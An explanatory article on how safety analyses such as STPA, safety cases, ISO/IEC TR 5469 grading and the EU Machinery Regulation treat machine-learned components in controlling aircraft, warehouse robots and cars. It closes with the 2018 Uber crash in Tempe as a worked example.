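# How Safety Arguments Represent Machine-Learned Components in the Control of Robots and Vehicles

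## Control loops, learned components and safety cases

Many robots, cars and aircraft now use software that engineers trained on data instead of writing by hand. For example, a neural network finds the lane in a camera image or estimates the distance to a pedestrian, and other software steers or brakes based on the result. Before such a machine goes into service, someone has to judge whether it is safe and how the trained network affects its safety. The people who do this draw on control engineering, which describes a machine as a loop of measurement and command, and on safety engineering, which has methods for tracing harm to its causes and for arguing that a design is safe enough. Both fields took shape before machines had components trained on data, and engineers and regulators have not yet agreed on how to include such components in these methods.

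Research in this area often uses the example of an aircraft that steers itself along the painted centre line of a runway or taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the line from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the wing, and an ordinary hand-written controller steers using that estimate. This is about as simple as a machine with a learned component can be, but it is still hard to construct a safety argument for it. Boeing built an experimental version, TaxiNet, for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Researchers still use the problem as a test case, for instance in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025).

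### Once round the loop

Safety engineers often draw a machine as a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down the page and information coming back up. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) builds this diagram from loops that all have the same parts. A controller sends control actions (commands such as "brake" or "turn left") to a controlled process and receives feedback about that process. The controller contains a process model, which is its beliefs about the process and its surroundings, and a decision rule (the handbook's term is "control algorithm") that uses those beliefs to select a control action.

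The word "belief" suits a human pilot, but in software it means the stored values the program acts on, whether or not they are correct. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain to control engineers that the process model corresponds to some form of state estimation and the control algorithm to a conventional controller design.

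Suppose the taxiing aircraft, the controlled process here, is a little to the right of the centre line and pointing slightly further right. The camera takes a picture, and the network uses it to compute the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the line, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) uses negative cross-track errors for positions left of the line and positive ones for positions to the right.

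Those two numbers go into the process model. The steering controller never receives the picture, so its decision rule treats the numbers as the aircraft's actual position. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a version in which the rule is a classical PID controller, which sets the steering from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The controller's tuning constants also count as part of the process model, because they encode assumptions about how the aircraft responds to steering. The wheel turns, the aircraft moves left, and the camera takes its next picture from a new place.

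That last link closes the loop, because the machine's actions change what it senses next. A small error in one estimate may be corrected at the next picture, but it may also move the aircraft to a position where the following estimates are worse, and errors then build up.

There are further levels above this loop. A pilot or remote operator may be able to stop the aircraft, and air traffic control clears it to move. Each level controls the one below it and receives feedback from it. An arrow in the diagram shows only that a command or signal can pass that way. The analysis then examines whether anyone obeys the command and whether the signal is correct.

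### Hazards and STPA

A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to harm under unfavourable conditions. Leveson and Thomas give an example that fits the taxiing aircraft: an aircraft on the ground leaves its designated taxiway, runway or apron. This may harm no one, since the aircraft may stop on grass. But designers have some control over whether it leaves the pavement and hardly any over what is beside the pavement, so the hazard is the useful thing to design against. A network error in interpreting the image is a possible cause of a hazard but is not itself a hazard in this sense. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that the aircraft must stay on its designated taxiway.

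Older hazard analysis methods, such as fault trees, mostly divide a system into components, estimate how often each one fails, and combine the results. This works when failures are random and each component behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system. Leveson and Thomas argue that neither assumption holds for software, because accidents can happen while every component meets its requirements. In one of their examples, the Mars Polar Lander deployed its landing legs, and very sensitive sensors on the legs produced false signals. The software's process model then wrongly showed that the lander had touched down, so the software shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the ground. Nothing had broken. Engineers had expected the sensor noise, but the software requirements did not mention it.

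System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is the method they propose instead. It has four steps.

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, and from these the hazards and the safety constraints.
2. They draw the control structure.
3. They take each control action in turn and look for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. These are the unsafe control actions.
4. They work backwards from each unsafe control action to the scenarios that could produce it. They also look for cases in which a safe command goes out and the machine does not carry it out, say because the steering jams.

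A control action can be unsafe in four ways, a list that the handbook calls provably complete. For the steering command of the taxiing aircraft they might come out like this:

- Not given: the controller sends no correction while the aircraft drifts towards the edge.
- Given: the controller commands a left turn while the aircraft is already close to the left edge.
- Mistimed: the correction comes when the aircraft is too near the edge to recover.
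- Held too long or too briefly: the controller keeps steering right after the aircraft has regained the line, and the aircraft runs across to the other side.

The handbook requires every entry to name a context, which must be the true state of the aircraft and never the controller's belief about it. "The controller steers left when it wrongly believes the aircraft is too far right" is a badly formed entry because the wrong belief is a cause, and causes belong to step four. This rule is important for learned perception because it separates the question of which commands are dangerous from the question of how the network might cause them. Analysts can answer the first question without examining the network's internals.

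At step four the handbook gives four reasons why a controller might issue an unsafe command: the controller fails, its decision rule is flawed, another controller sends it an unsafe input, or its process model does not match reality. The taxiing network mostly affects safety through the last of these. In one example, Fremont and colleagues found that the aircraft tracked the line erratically on clear afternoons, when its own shadow entered the picture. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour stopped. They also reran their failed tests with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates, and every run succeeded, so the steering rule was sound but had been acting on wrong estimates.

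Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They advocate the method and cite workshop presentations for the comparisons, so the claim deserves some caution. A more important limit here, which they openly acknowledge, is that STPA is a worst-case method. It lists behaviours to prevent but does not estimate how often they will occur. Engineers also need that estimate when a component is certain to be wrong some of the time.

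### Why learned components resist specification

A learned component is a part of a machine's software whose behaviour comes from training on data. The literature usually calls it a "learning-enabled component", or LEC. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, the page of the programme that funded TaxiNet, defines the term using background knowledge "acquired and updated" through learning, a definition broad enough to include software that keeps learning in service. Regulators are more restrictive. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" systems from "learning" ones, and that its first approvals will cover only networks that stay fixed once they are in use.

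The usual way to make software safe is to specify what it must do and then verify the code against that specification. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, describes civil aviation certification as based on the idea that engineers completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. Learned components cause a problem at the specification step, because engineers tend to use training where they cannot write the specification. The Vanderbilt Institute for Software Integrated Systems' *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or computers that run physical machinery) gives the example of a car that follows its lane. Programming the image processing by hand would be very complex, so engineers train a network on pictures of the road paired with a human driver's actions.

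*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) treats the training examples of a learned component as its specification, in place of a written text. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input, so safety depends on the network behaving sensibly on inputs between the examples.

The taxiing network's specification, to output the true distance and angle, is clear as a statement about the aircraft, but the network's input is a picture. To check the software against the specification, someone would have to say which pictures go with which positions, in every light and weather and with every pattern of worn paint, and nobody could write that mapping down. Learned perception also has no older algorithm to compare it with, as some other learned components do. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins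 that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces a slower conventional algorithm. Engineers could presumably compare the network with that algorithm, and the FAA has agreed with Collins on a way to certify it. The network is also purely advisory, with a pilot always in the loop.

Opacity is a separate problem. In ordinary avionics software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but no one can trace requirements to the weights of a deep network in this way. Test coverage is also of little use. In ordinary code, it measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, so testers can use a low figure to detect untested parts. In a neural network, every neuron is active to some degree on every input, so a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A network may also give right answers for bad reasons. The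 National Academies mention one that distinguished bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background.

Engineers measure a learned component's performance as a frequency over a sample of test data. A trained network still responds consistently to similar inputs, so its output is not random, as Bezzecchi and colleagues rightly insist. But the frequency can hide poor performance on rare cases, because training tends to favor accuracy on common cases over rare ones, and it holds only as long as the machine meets conditions like those in the sample. Mathematical proofs about networks exist, but the National Academies judge them too restrictive and too hard to scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. The Vanderbilt Institute for Software Integrated Systems considers test data alone generally insufficient to find all the edge cases of a safety-critical system.

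### The safety case

If nobody can verify the network against a specification, someone has to argue for the machine's safety in another way, and set the argument out so that others can attack it. The established form for this is the safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The UK Ministry of Defence, whose guidance is in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), wants the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The safety consultancy Adelard builds its cases from claims, arguments and evidence. For the taxiing aircraft, in three lines:

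- Claim: while taxiing by day in dry weather, the aircraft stays on the taxiway.
- Argument: the steering controller keeps the aircraft on the taxiway as long as the estimated position is close enough to the true one, and in these conditions the network's estimates are that close.
- Evidence: a mathematical analysis of the steering controller, and tests of the network on pictures taken by day in dry weather.

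Most of the difficulty is in the middle line. Somebody has to put a figure on "close enough", based on what the aircraft needs and not on what the network achieves. The ministry's guidance requires this kind of link. Engineers must be able to trace each derived requirement to its source and show that the derived requirements are sufficient to meet the ones they came from. The tests also cover a sample of pictures one at a time, while the claim is about a moving aircraft whose every steering command changes the next picture.

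Aviation does not yet have a standard for doing this. European and American standards bodies are jointly writing one for machine learning, known in Europe as ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first release in mid-2026. They expected it to cover only the less critical grades of airborne function, because the committee had not agreed on guidance for the two most critical. The European working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A US report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work up to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to use and certify such components with confidence.

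To turn the three lines into a case that a regulator could accept, engineers need to answer four questions. The first is where the learned component sits in the control loop, which here means whether the taxiing network is a sensor or part of the controller. The second is how an error in the network's output leads to a hazard for the aircraft, since many errors do no harm. The third is how large an error the aircraft can tolerate, and in which conditions, because engineers need this to set a definite requirement for the network. The fourth is how test results on images support a claim about the aircraft.

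## Where a learned component sits in the control loop

Before anyone can trace a wrong position estimate to a wrong steering command, they have to draw the taxiing network somewhere in the control structure. The loop in the *STPA Handbook* has no place marked "neural network", and engineers use trained networks in at least five positions:

- Source of feedback: the network is part of a sensor. It turns raw measurements into a reading such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", and the controller uses that reading as it would use one from a radar.
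- Updater of the process model: the network is part of the controller. It interprets incoming feedback, often together with what the controller already believes, and changes the stored beliefs. A tracker that keeps a running map of nearby people and vehicles does this.
- Decision rule: the network receives a finished description of the situation and selects the control action, for example how hard to brake at a given distance and closing speed.
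- Whole controller: a single network goes from sensor data to control action. The lane-following car that learns from a human driver is an example. Any beliefs about the road are somewhere in the network's internal values, where an analyst cannot simply look them up.
- Monitor of another controller: the network watches another component and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback, for example when the camera pictures no longer resemble the training pictures.

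How a learned component can fail depends on its position in the control loop. A learned decision rule can choose the wrong action even when the process model is correct. A learned monitor that misses a problem does harm only if the component it monitors is wrong at the same moment, but a false alarm can be dangerous by itself, for example if it stops an aircraft on an active runway. When the whole controller is learned, the analyst can hardly separate errors in its process model from errors in its decisions. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps of STPA, which assume engineered components, for trained control policies.

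### The taxiing network drawn twice

The analyst may draw the camera and the network as one box, a position sensor that sends the cross-track error and the heading error to the steering controller. One of the unsafe control actions described earlier is a left turn commanded when the aircraft is already close to the left edge. This drawing leads the analyst to look for faults in the readings that could make a sound steering rule command that turn. The network may report that the aircraft is two metres right of the line when it is two metres left. The estimate may arrive so late that it describes where the aircraft used to be. Or the network's software may crash, and the controller may keep steering by the last numbers it received.

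These scenarios are useful, and the drawing also leads to a familiar requirement, an accuracy in metres and degrees. But engineers tend to associate sensors with noise, meaning small errors that scatter around the true value and average out over many readings. The errors the shadow causes in TaxiNet are likely to persist instead, because the shadow stays in view from one picture to the next. The single box also makes it easy to overlook that the camera was working properly and the picture was accurate.

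In the other drawing, the network is inside the controller. The camera alone is the sensor, the picture is the feedback, and the network uses the picture to update the controller's process model. The shadow case then matches one of the handbook's causes of a wrong process model, in which a controller receives correct feedback but interprets it wrongly. The analyst will want to know which pictures the network was trained on, and whether it could mistake the edge of a shadow or a strip of tar for paint. This drawing also leads the analyst to ask about the rest of the process model. For example, a run of wrong estimates stays in the PID controller's accumulated error and can keep distorting the steering after the network's estimates are correct again.

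The process-model drawing puts the connection between the network and the steering rule inside a box, so an analyst can easily overlook late or missing estimates. If a pilot's display or a monitor uses the same estimates, one network error can give wrong estimates to both the controller and the pilot or monitor meant to catch its mistakes. An analyst would notice this shared dependence sooner if the drawing showed the network as a separate sensor box with two arrows leaving it.

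An analyst can make both drawings with modest extra work. The list of unsafe steering commands should be the same for both, since it depends on the aircraft's true state, and only the search for causes changes. Neither drawing includes the people who chose the training pictures.

### Training and layers as control loops

Most published analyses also left those people out. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, searched for papers that applied STPA to learning or autonomous systems. They found 144 and kept 31, published between 2015 and 2023, most often about road vehicles. In 29 of the 31, the control structure covered only the system in operation. The other two, both on the safety and security of autonomous vehicles, also modelled development. Qi and colleagues consider the omission of development a serious gap. Operational failures of ordinary components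 usually contain enough information to find the root cause, but a network's failure may come from its data, architecture or training, and nobody can find such a cause by watching operation alone.

Qi and colleagues also criticize all 31 papers in their survey for treating the learned component as one indivisible box. That is acceptable when engineers understand a component's specification and implementation well. For a neural network, they argue, it can be more effective to look for causes inside it, layer by layer.

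The DeepSTPA method keeps STPA's steps but enlarges the control structure in two ways. It adds control loops for a neural network's data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with the developers as controllers. It also divides the network into its layers and represents the signals between them as control actions.

The worked example is an automatic emergency brake with a deep Q-network as its decision rule. Such a network estimates, for each action it could take, the total future reward, and the software picks the action with the highest estimate. The reward is a score that the developers define, with penalties for collisions and other unwanted outcomes. For comparison, Qi and colleagues took an earlier STPA of an emergency brake made of sensors, a controller and actuators. Ordinary STPA readily finds that the braking component may fail to provide the correct action signal. DeepSTPA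 added four entries:

- The developer designs an incomplete reward function, for instance one that neglects a secondary goal.
- The developer chooses wrong hyperparameters, the settings that govern training.
- A convolutional layer, which scans its input with small filters, has filters that are too large or moves them in steps that are too long, and so extracts too little information.
- The highest reward that the network estimates differs from the highest reward actually available.

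Qi and colleagues rate STPA's coverage of hazards and causes as partial and DeepSTPA's as comprehensive, though they rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. These are their own ratings, not counts of faults found in a real brake. They call the result unsurprising, because a diagram with more control actions yields more unsafe ones. The comparison therefore does not show whether the extra entries are useful, and each needs to be checked individually.

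The two entries about developers are good because a developer has responsibilities, issues something like commands (a reward function, a data set, a decision to release), receives test results as feedback, and can hold false beliefs about the network. "The developer approves a reward function that has no penalty for braking too late" identifies an action and a person who could have acted otherwise, so an analyst can ask what that person knew and which review should have caught the omission.

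The entries about layers are much weaker. The size of a filter is fixed during design, so it can't be given, withheld or mistimed on the road, and the entry includes no state of the car in which that size is dangerous. STPA also requires the analyst to write down what each controller is responsible for. Individual layers have no assigned responsibilities, because training adjusts all the layers together until the final output scores well, and no one specifies the values in between.

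No value inside a layer of a neural network is safe or unsafe in itself, because its effect on the network's command depends on the weights that the next layer applies to it. For example, many networks use units that compute max(0, *z*), which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. If an engineer doubles all the weights and offsets that feed one layer of such units, the layer's outputs double. If the engineer then halves the weights that the next layer applies to those outputs, the network issues exactly the same commands as before. An analyst could still define a layer's unsafe action as an output that leads the whole network to a wrong command in a given situation, but then saying that the layer acts unsafely would add nothing to saying that the network does.

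An exception is when engineers sometimes train an intermediate stage against its own labels, for example to outline every pedestrian in the image before a later stage chooses a path. They have then specified what the stage should produce, so it can have its own box in the diagram and its own responsibility.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier method from the same group that handled this better. It was applied to an underwater robot that finds its dock with a camera and an object detector. The paper calls problems in training and inside the network "latent hazards" because they cannot lead directly to a mishap. For instance, inaccurate labels may lower the detector's accuracy, and misclassification may then send the robot off course. In STPA, latent hazards are causes and belong in step four. A poorly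 chosen filter also belongs there because it is one possible reason why the brake gives no signal.

The idea of including development has since gained support. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends considering the whole system around an AI component before focusing hazard analysis on the component. Its diagram of that system includes the designers, the training and the data providers.

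### A warehouse robot in 2026

Recent industrial work still leaves development out of the drawing. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), presented at MIT's STPA workshop in March 2026, describes an Amazon Robotics analysis of a robot that carries inventory around a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second, among people, day and night. A learned perception system combines data from a laser scanner and a depth camera into a "world state", which a path planner and a motion controller act on. One safety constraint limits the robot to 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person, and to 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre.

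Negri lists nine unsafe control actions. Seven concern the motion controller or the path planner. In one of these, the motion controller issues no stop command while a person is within braking distance. The other two concern the perception system, which Negri draws as a separate controller whose control action is to update the world state. The update can come too late, or it can be wrong with high confidence when the input is unlike the training data.

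This third way to draw a perception network has the advantage that the analyst must also check the network's output against the four ways of being unsafe. But it blurs the handbook's distinction between contexts and causes. Unfamiliar input is a reason the motion controller might fail to stop, not a state of the warehouse in which some command is dangerous. Negri's own tables support this, since three of the causal scenarios appear under both the wrong update and the missing stop command.

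The scenarios are the best part of the analysis, and in most of them the process model is wrong but no hardware is broken. In one, staff wear yellow vests that do not match the training data. In another, the colour of the warehouse lighting shifts, and the network's accuracy falls from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months without triggering an alarm. In a third, fifteen people and eight other robots crowd the scene, and the total delay reaches 116 milliseconds although each component is within its specification. That is long enough for the robot to travel about 23 centimetres at full speed. Some of the figures may be illustrative, since one scenario has 50 robots running in a system designed for 20, but the stated limit for a zone is 40.

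The vest and lighting examples involve people who collect data and decide when to retrain, but Negri's control structure includes only a human operator, the robot's controller and the robot. The safety requirements therefore apply to the software or the operator, and none covers who selects the training pictures. One requires the perception system to detect at least 98 per cent of hazards across 50,000 scenarios. That would still allow a thousand misses, and Negri does not derive the 98 per cent threshold from the braking distance. Negri also represents the perception network as a single box, which is probably the right choice given the trouble with layers.

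Negri's remedy is a supervisor between the operator and the robot's controller. It checks for unfamiliar inputs, drift, delays and failing sensors, and can slow the robot as well as stop it. If the check for unfamiliar inputs were a trained network, it would be a learned component in the monitor position. The supervisor is still a proposal. The slides list all eight safety requirements as satisfied, but Amazon had not yet scheduled the pilot with ten robots.

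### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 grades a component

Standards committees have approached the question through functional safety, the branch of safety engineering concerned with functions that bring a machine to a safe state or keep it there. An example of such a safety function is a light barrier that stops a press when a hand crosses it. The main international standard for safety functions, IEC 61508, assumes conventional software development. In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, on what to do when AI is involved. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. The report offers guidance, not binding requirements, and presents its grading scheme as an example.

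The scheme has two scales. The first, the usage level, depends on what the AI technology does in relation to the safety-related system:

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | It runs in the safety-related system, and automated decisions based on it are possible |
| A2 | It runs in the safety-related system, but only for purposes such as diagnostics, without automated decisions |
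| B1 | Engineers use it only during development, and the resulting function can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Engineers use it only during development, and no automated decisions are possible |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | It is outside the safety function, and segregation and behaviour control prevent any effect on it |

The other scale, the technology class, depends on how well engineers can assure the technology. For Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. For Class II they are not, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap. For Class III, no known methods fill it. Parts of one component can belong to different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely Class II or III.

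The component's level and class together determine what the developer can do. At level D, existing standards suffice for every class, and the component may keep learning in service. At every other level, learning has to stop before operation. A Class II component at these levels also needs a suitable set of extra requirements, and the report identifies no adequate set for a Class III component.

Classifying the taxiing network is only an exercise, because aviation has its own standards. If nothing else keeps the aircraft on the taxiway, steering is the safety function. The network then seems to belong in A1, because the steering rule acts automatically on its estimates and a wrong estimate affects the steering without anyone intervening. One could argue for A2 because the network only measures, while the hand-written rule decides. The report does not specify whether a component that supplies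 the only input to an automatic decision takes part in that decision.

If the designer adds an independent guard that locates the aircraft by satellite and brakes if it gets too close to the edge, the designer can name the guard as the safety function and call the steering ordinary control. The network's grade then drops to C, although its weights have not changed. The grade is C rather than D because the network's errors affect how often the guard has to act, and the report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system.

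For a guard that acts only occasionally, the frequency of accidents is roughly the number of demands per year multiplied by the probability that the guard fails on a demand. Suppose the guard fails once in a thousand demands. If the network steers the aircraft towards the edge once a year, the guard will fail to prevent an excursion about once in a thousand years. If a change in the paint or the weather makes the network steer towards the edge once a week, the same guard will fail to prevent an excursion about once in nineteen years.

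The line between C and D has already caused difficulty in practice. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system for fuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Trained models estimate the size of a leak and forecast how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate shutdown, run by conventional logic, triggers when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. In control-structure terms, the models update the process model of a human controller. Flehmig and colleagues grade the models D because the shutdown works independently of them. But the forecast is meant to let operators avoid the shutdown, which changes the demand rate, so by the report's own example the grade should be C. The grade matters because a Class III model is acceptable at D but has no known route to acceptance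 at C.

A learned monitor is also hard to grade, because it could be A2 if the safety function relies on its diagnosis, or C if it provides extra risk reduction that nobody counts on. The class is even harder to assign. The taxiing network could be Class II or Class III depending on whether adequate methods for assuring such networks exist, and engineers have not agreed on that. The usage level also doesn't record where a component sits in the loop. A learned sensor, a learned decision rule and an entire learned controller can all be A1, although an analyst would look for quite different causes in each.

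A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because existing general functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a development tool. Developers are to use it alongside existing functional safety standards. Negri expected publication in 2026. According to the status page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the vote on the committee draft of Part 3, a collection of examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

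### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers warehouse robots but not aircraft. Annex I Part A lists products that an outside assessor, called a notified body, must always examine. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machinery that contains such systems.

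Lawyers and safety researchers disagree about which learned components Part A covers. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (2025), Wolny, Vock and colleagues, who work for German public authorities and a research institute, take "self-evolving" to mean that the system keeps learning in use. Part A would then exclude a network that is fixed after training. The law firm Gowling WLG takes a broader view in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), where it says that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions needs a notified body. The narrower reading fits the wording better, because a fixed network does not evolve in use. Gowling WLG itself describes the related design rules as keeping the machine within limits however its behaviour evolves in operation.

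The disagreement may matter little for now. Part B of the same annex covers both protective devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions, whether or not they use machine learning. These need assessment by a notified body only if the manufacturer has not fully applied harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law. Wolny and colleagues point out that a fixed person-detection network may therefore need outside assessment under either reading until such a standard exists for it. After that, the two readings will lead to different results.

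Under the EU's AI Act, a learned safety component that needed assessment by a notified body used to count as high-risk and had to meet further requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. In June 2026, Parliament and Council amended the Act to remove machinery from its directly applicable high-risk rules (Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* dates the adoption to the 16th and 29th). The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead. Social Europe's opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that workers lose protection in the meantime and warns that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking.

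Under the regulation, as under the ISO scheme, much depends on what the manufacturer calls the safety function. Negri's robot has a simple proximity check alongside its learned perception. A manufacturer might call that check the safety function and treat the network as ordinary navigation. The network would then probably not need assessment by a notified body, even though in Negri's analysis the command to stop for a person depends on the network.

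## What it means for a learned component to contribute to a hazard

Renaming the safety function on paper does not change what the robot does. To find out how much a learned component matters for safety, an analyst has to start from the hazards and ask three different questions about each one:

- Contribution: can the component's output help bring the machine into the hazard?
- Authority: how much of that output reaches the actuators (the steering, brakes or motors) unchecked?
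- Sensitivity: how far does the chance of the hazard move when the component's error grows or shrinks?

Whether a component contributes to a hazard, how much authority it has, and how sensitive the hazard is to its errors are separate questions. Suppose the taxiing aircraft follows the centre line of a narrow taxiway, with 2.5 metres of pavement to spare outside its wheels, and then follows the line down a runway with 20 metres to spare. In both places a large enough error in the network's position estimate can steer the aircraft off the pavement, so the network contributes to the hazard. Its authority is also the same in both, because the steering controller acts on every estimate. But if the network's worst errors grow from 2 metres to 3, the aircraft may leave the taxiway, while on the runway the extra metre makes practically no difference. The sensitivity here depends on the width of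 the pavement, which is not a property of the network.

The models that forecast the spread of hydrogen during ship fuelling are nearly the reverse case. They have no authority in this sense, since their output goes to operators and does not control any valves. But if operators rely on the forecast when deciding whether to act, the chance of a dangerous build-up of gas could depend heavily on how good the forecast is.

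Designers often limit a network's authority, for instance by capping the steering angle it can command, but this does not always reduce the sensitivity. A small steering error still takes an aircraft off a taxiway if it lasts long enough. Calculating sensitivity requires a model of how often and how badly the network errs, so analysts usually have to start with contribution.

### Four hazard contribution modes

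*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies a component's contributions to hazards by whether its output was expected and whether it was accurate. Output is expected if the requirements cover the input and the component performs at least as well as it did in validation. Output is unexpected if nobody anticipated it and it did not appear in validation.

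An output is accurate if it lies within stated bounds around a reference value. The reference is the true value where one is available, and otherwise the best value according to the loss or reward function that the developers chose for training. Accuracy here describes a single output, not the percentage of correct answers on a test set.

The two distinctions give four modes, each with an example:

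- Expected and accurate: a lane-keeping network locates lane markings and estimates the car's distance from them. Roadworks have replaced the markings, but the old ones are still visible, and the training data included no such roads. The network locates the old markings correctly and measures the distance to them correctly, and the car drifts into the neighbouring lane.
- Expected with error: on an ordinary road, errors from the sensor, its mounting and the image processing add up, and the network estimates that the lane boundary is farther away than it is. A steering command meant to keep the car in its lane takes it out.
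- Unexpected and accurate: a drone has learned to avoid collisions by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It has learned that banking left often earns the highest reward. Another aircraft suddenly appears head-on at close range, where the rules of the air require both to bank right. The drone banks left and the other pilot banks right. Because they are facing each other, both move to the same side.
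- Unexpected with error: a pedestrian detector with good average scores misses a person in dark clothing against a dark background, and the car does not brake.

In two of the four modes, the network's output contains no significant error. Smith and colleagues use three separate limits to explain how such output can be dangerous. The accuracy bounds determine which outputs count as accurate. The requirement determines how large an error can get before the component has failed. The safety threshold determines when the output can put the whole system in a hazardous state.

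These limits can come in any order, and a safety threshold can apply to errors in one direction only. Suppose a network estimates a car's distance from the right-hand lane marking, which has a crash barrier just behind it. Estimates within 10 centimetres of the true distance count as accurate, and the requirement allows errors of up to 20 centimetres. An overestimate of more than 5 centimetres brings the car too close to the barrier. An underestimate only makes the car keep further left, where it has plenty of room.

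| Estimated distance | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm too long | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 cm too long | Yes | Yes | No |
| 15 cm too long | No | Yes | No |
| 25 cm too long | No | No | No |
| 15 cm too short | No | Yes | Yes |
| 25 cm too short | No | No | Yes |

Estimates that are 8 or 15 centimetres too long contribute to the hazard even though the network has not failed, while an estimate that is 25 centimetres too short is a failure that does not contribute to it. Engineers traditionally examine components with a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. This analysis would leave out the two overestimates, so Smith and colleagues propose using their modes alongside it.

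If a component meets its requirement and still contributes to a hazard, the requirement is flawed, as it was for the Mars Polar Lander. The requirement in the table should have allowed only 5 centimetres on the barrier side. But a tighter figure would not help the car that follows the old lane markings, because the network is measuring the distance to the wrong line.

Whether the output was expected mainly affects the choice of remedy. Developers can reduce expected contributions in advance by penalising them in the loss function or by including known dangerous conditions in the training and test data. Unexpected contributions are more likely to need measures that work during operation, such as a monitor or a second component built differently. Smith and colleagues also provide a pattern for arguing that developers have dealt with a mode.

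### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator was in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator, obtained the car's recorded data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of the last seconds before the crash.

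The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as "other" (an unknown object). It switched several times between those two classes, and later between "other" and bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

The wrong labels contributed to the hazard mainly through the rules that used them. The software used an object's class and earlier positions to predict its path, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as stationary. As a result, it repeatedly predicted that a woman walking across the road would stay where she was or move along the next lane.

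At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. The software then began what Uber called action suppression, holding back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator that this was happening. Uber had added the delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

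When the second was over, the car could not avoid the collision within Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

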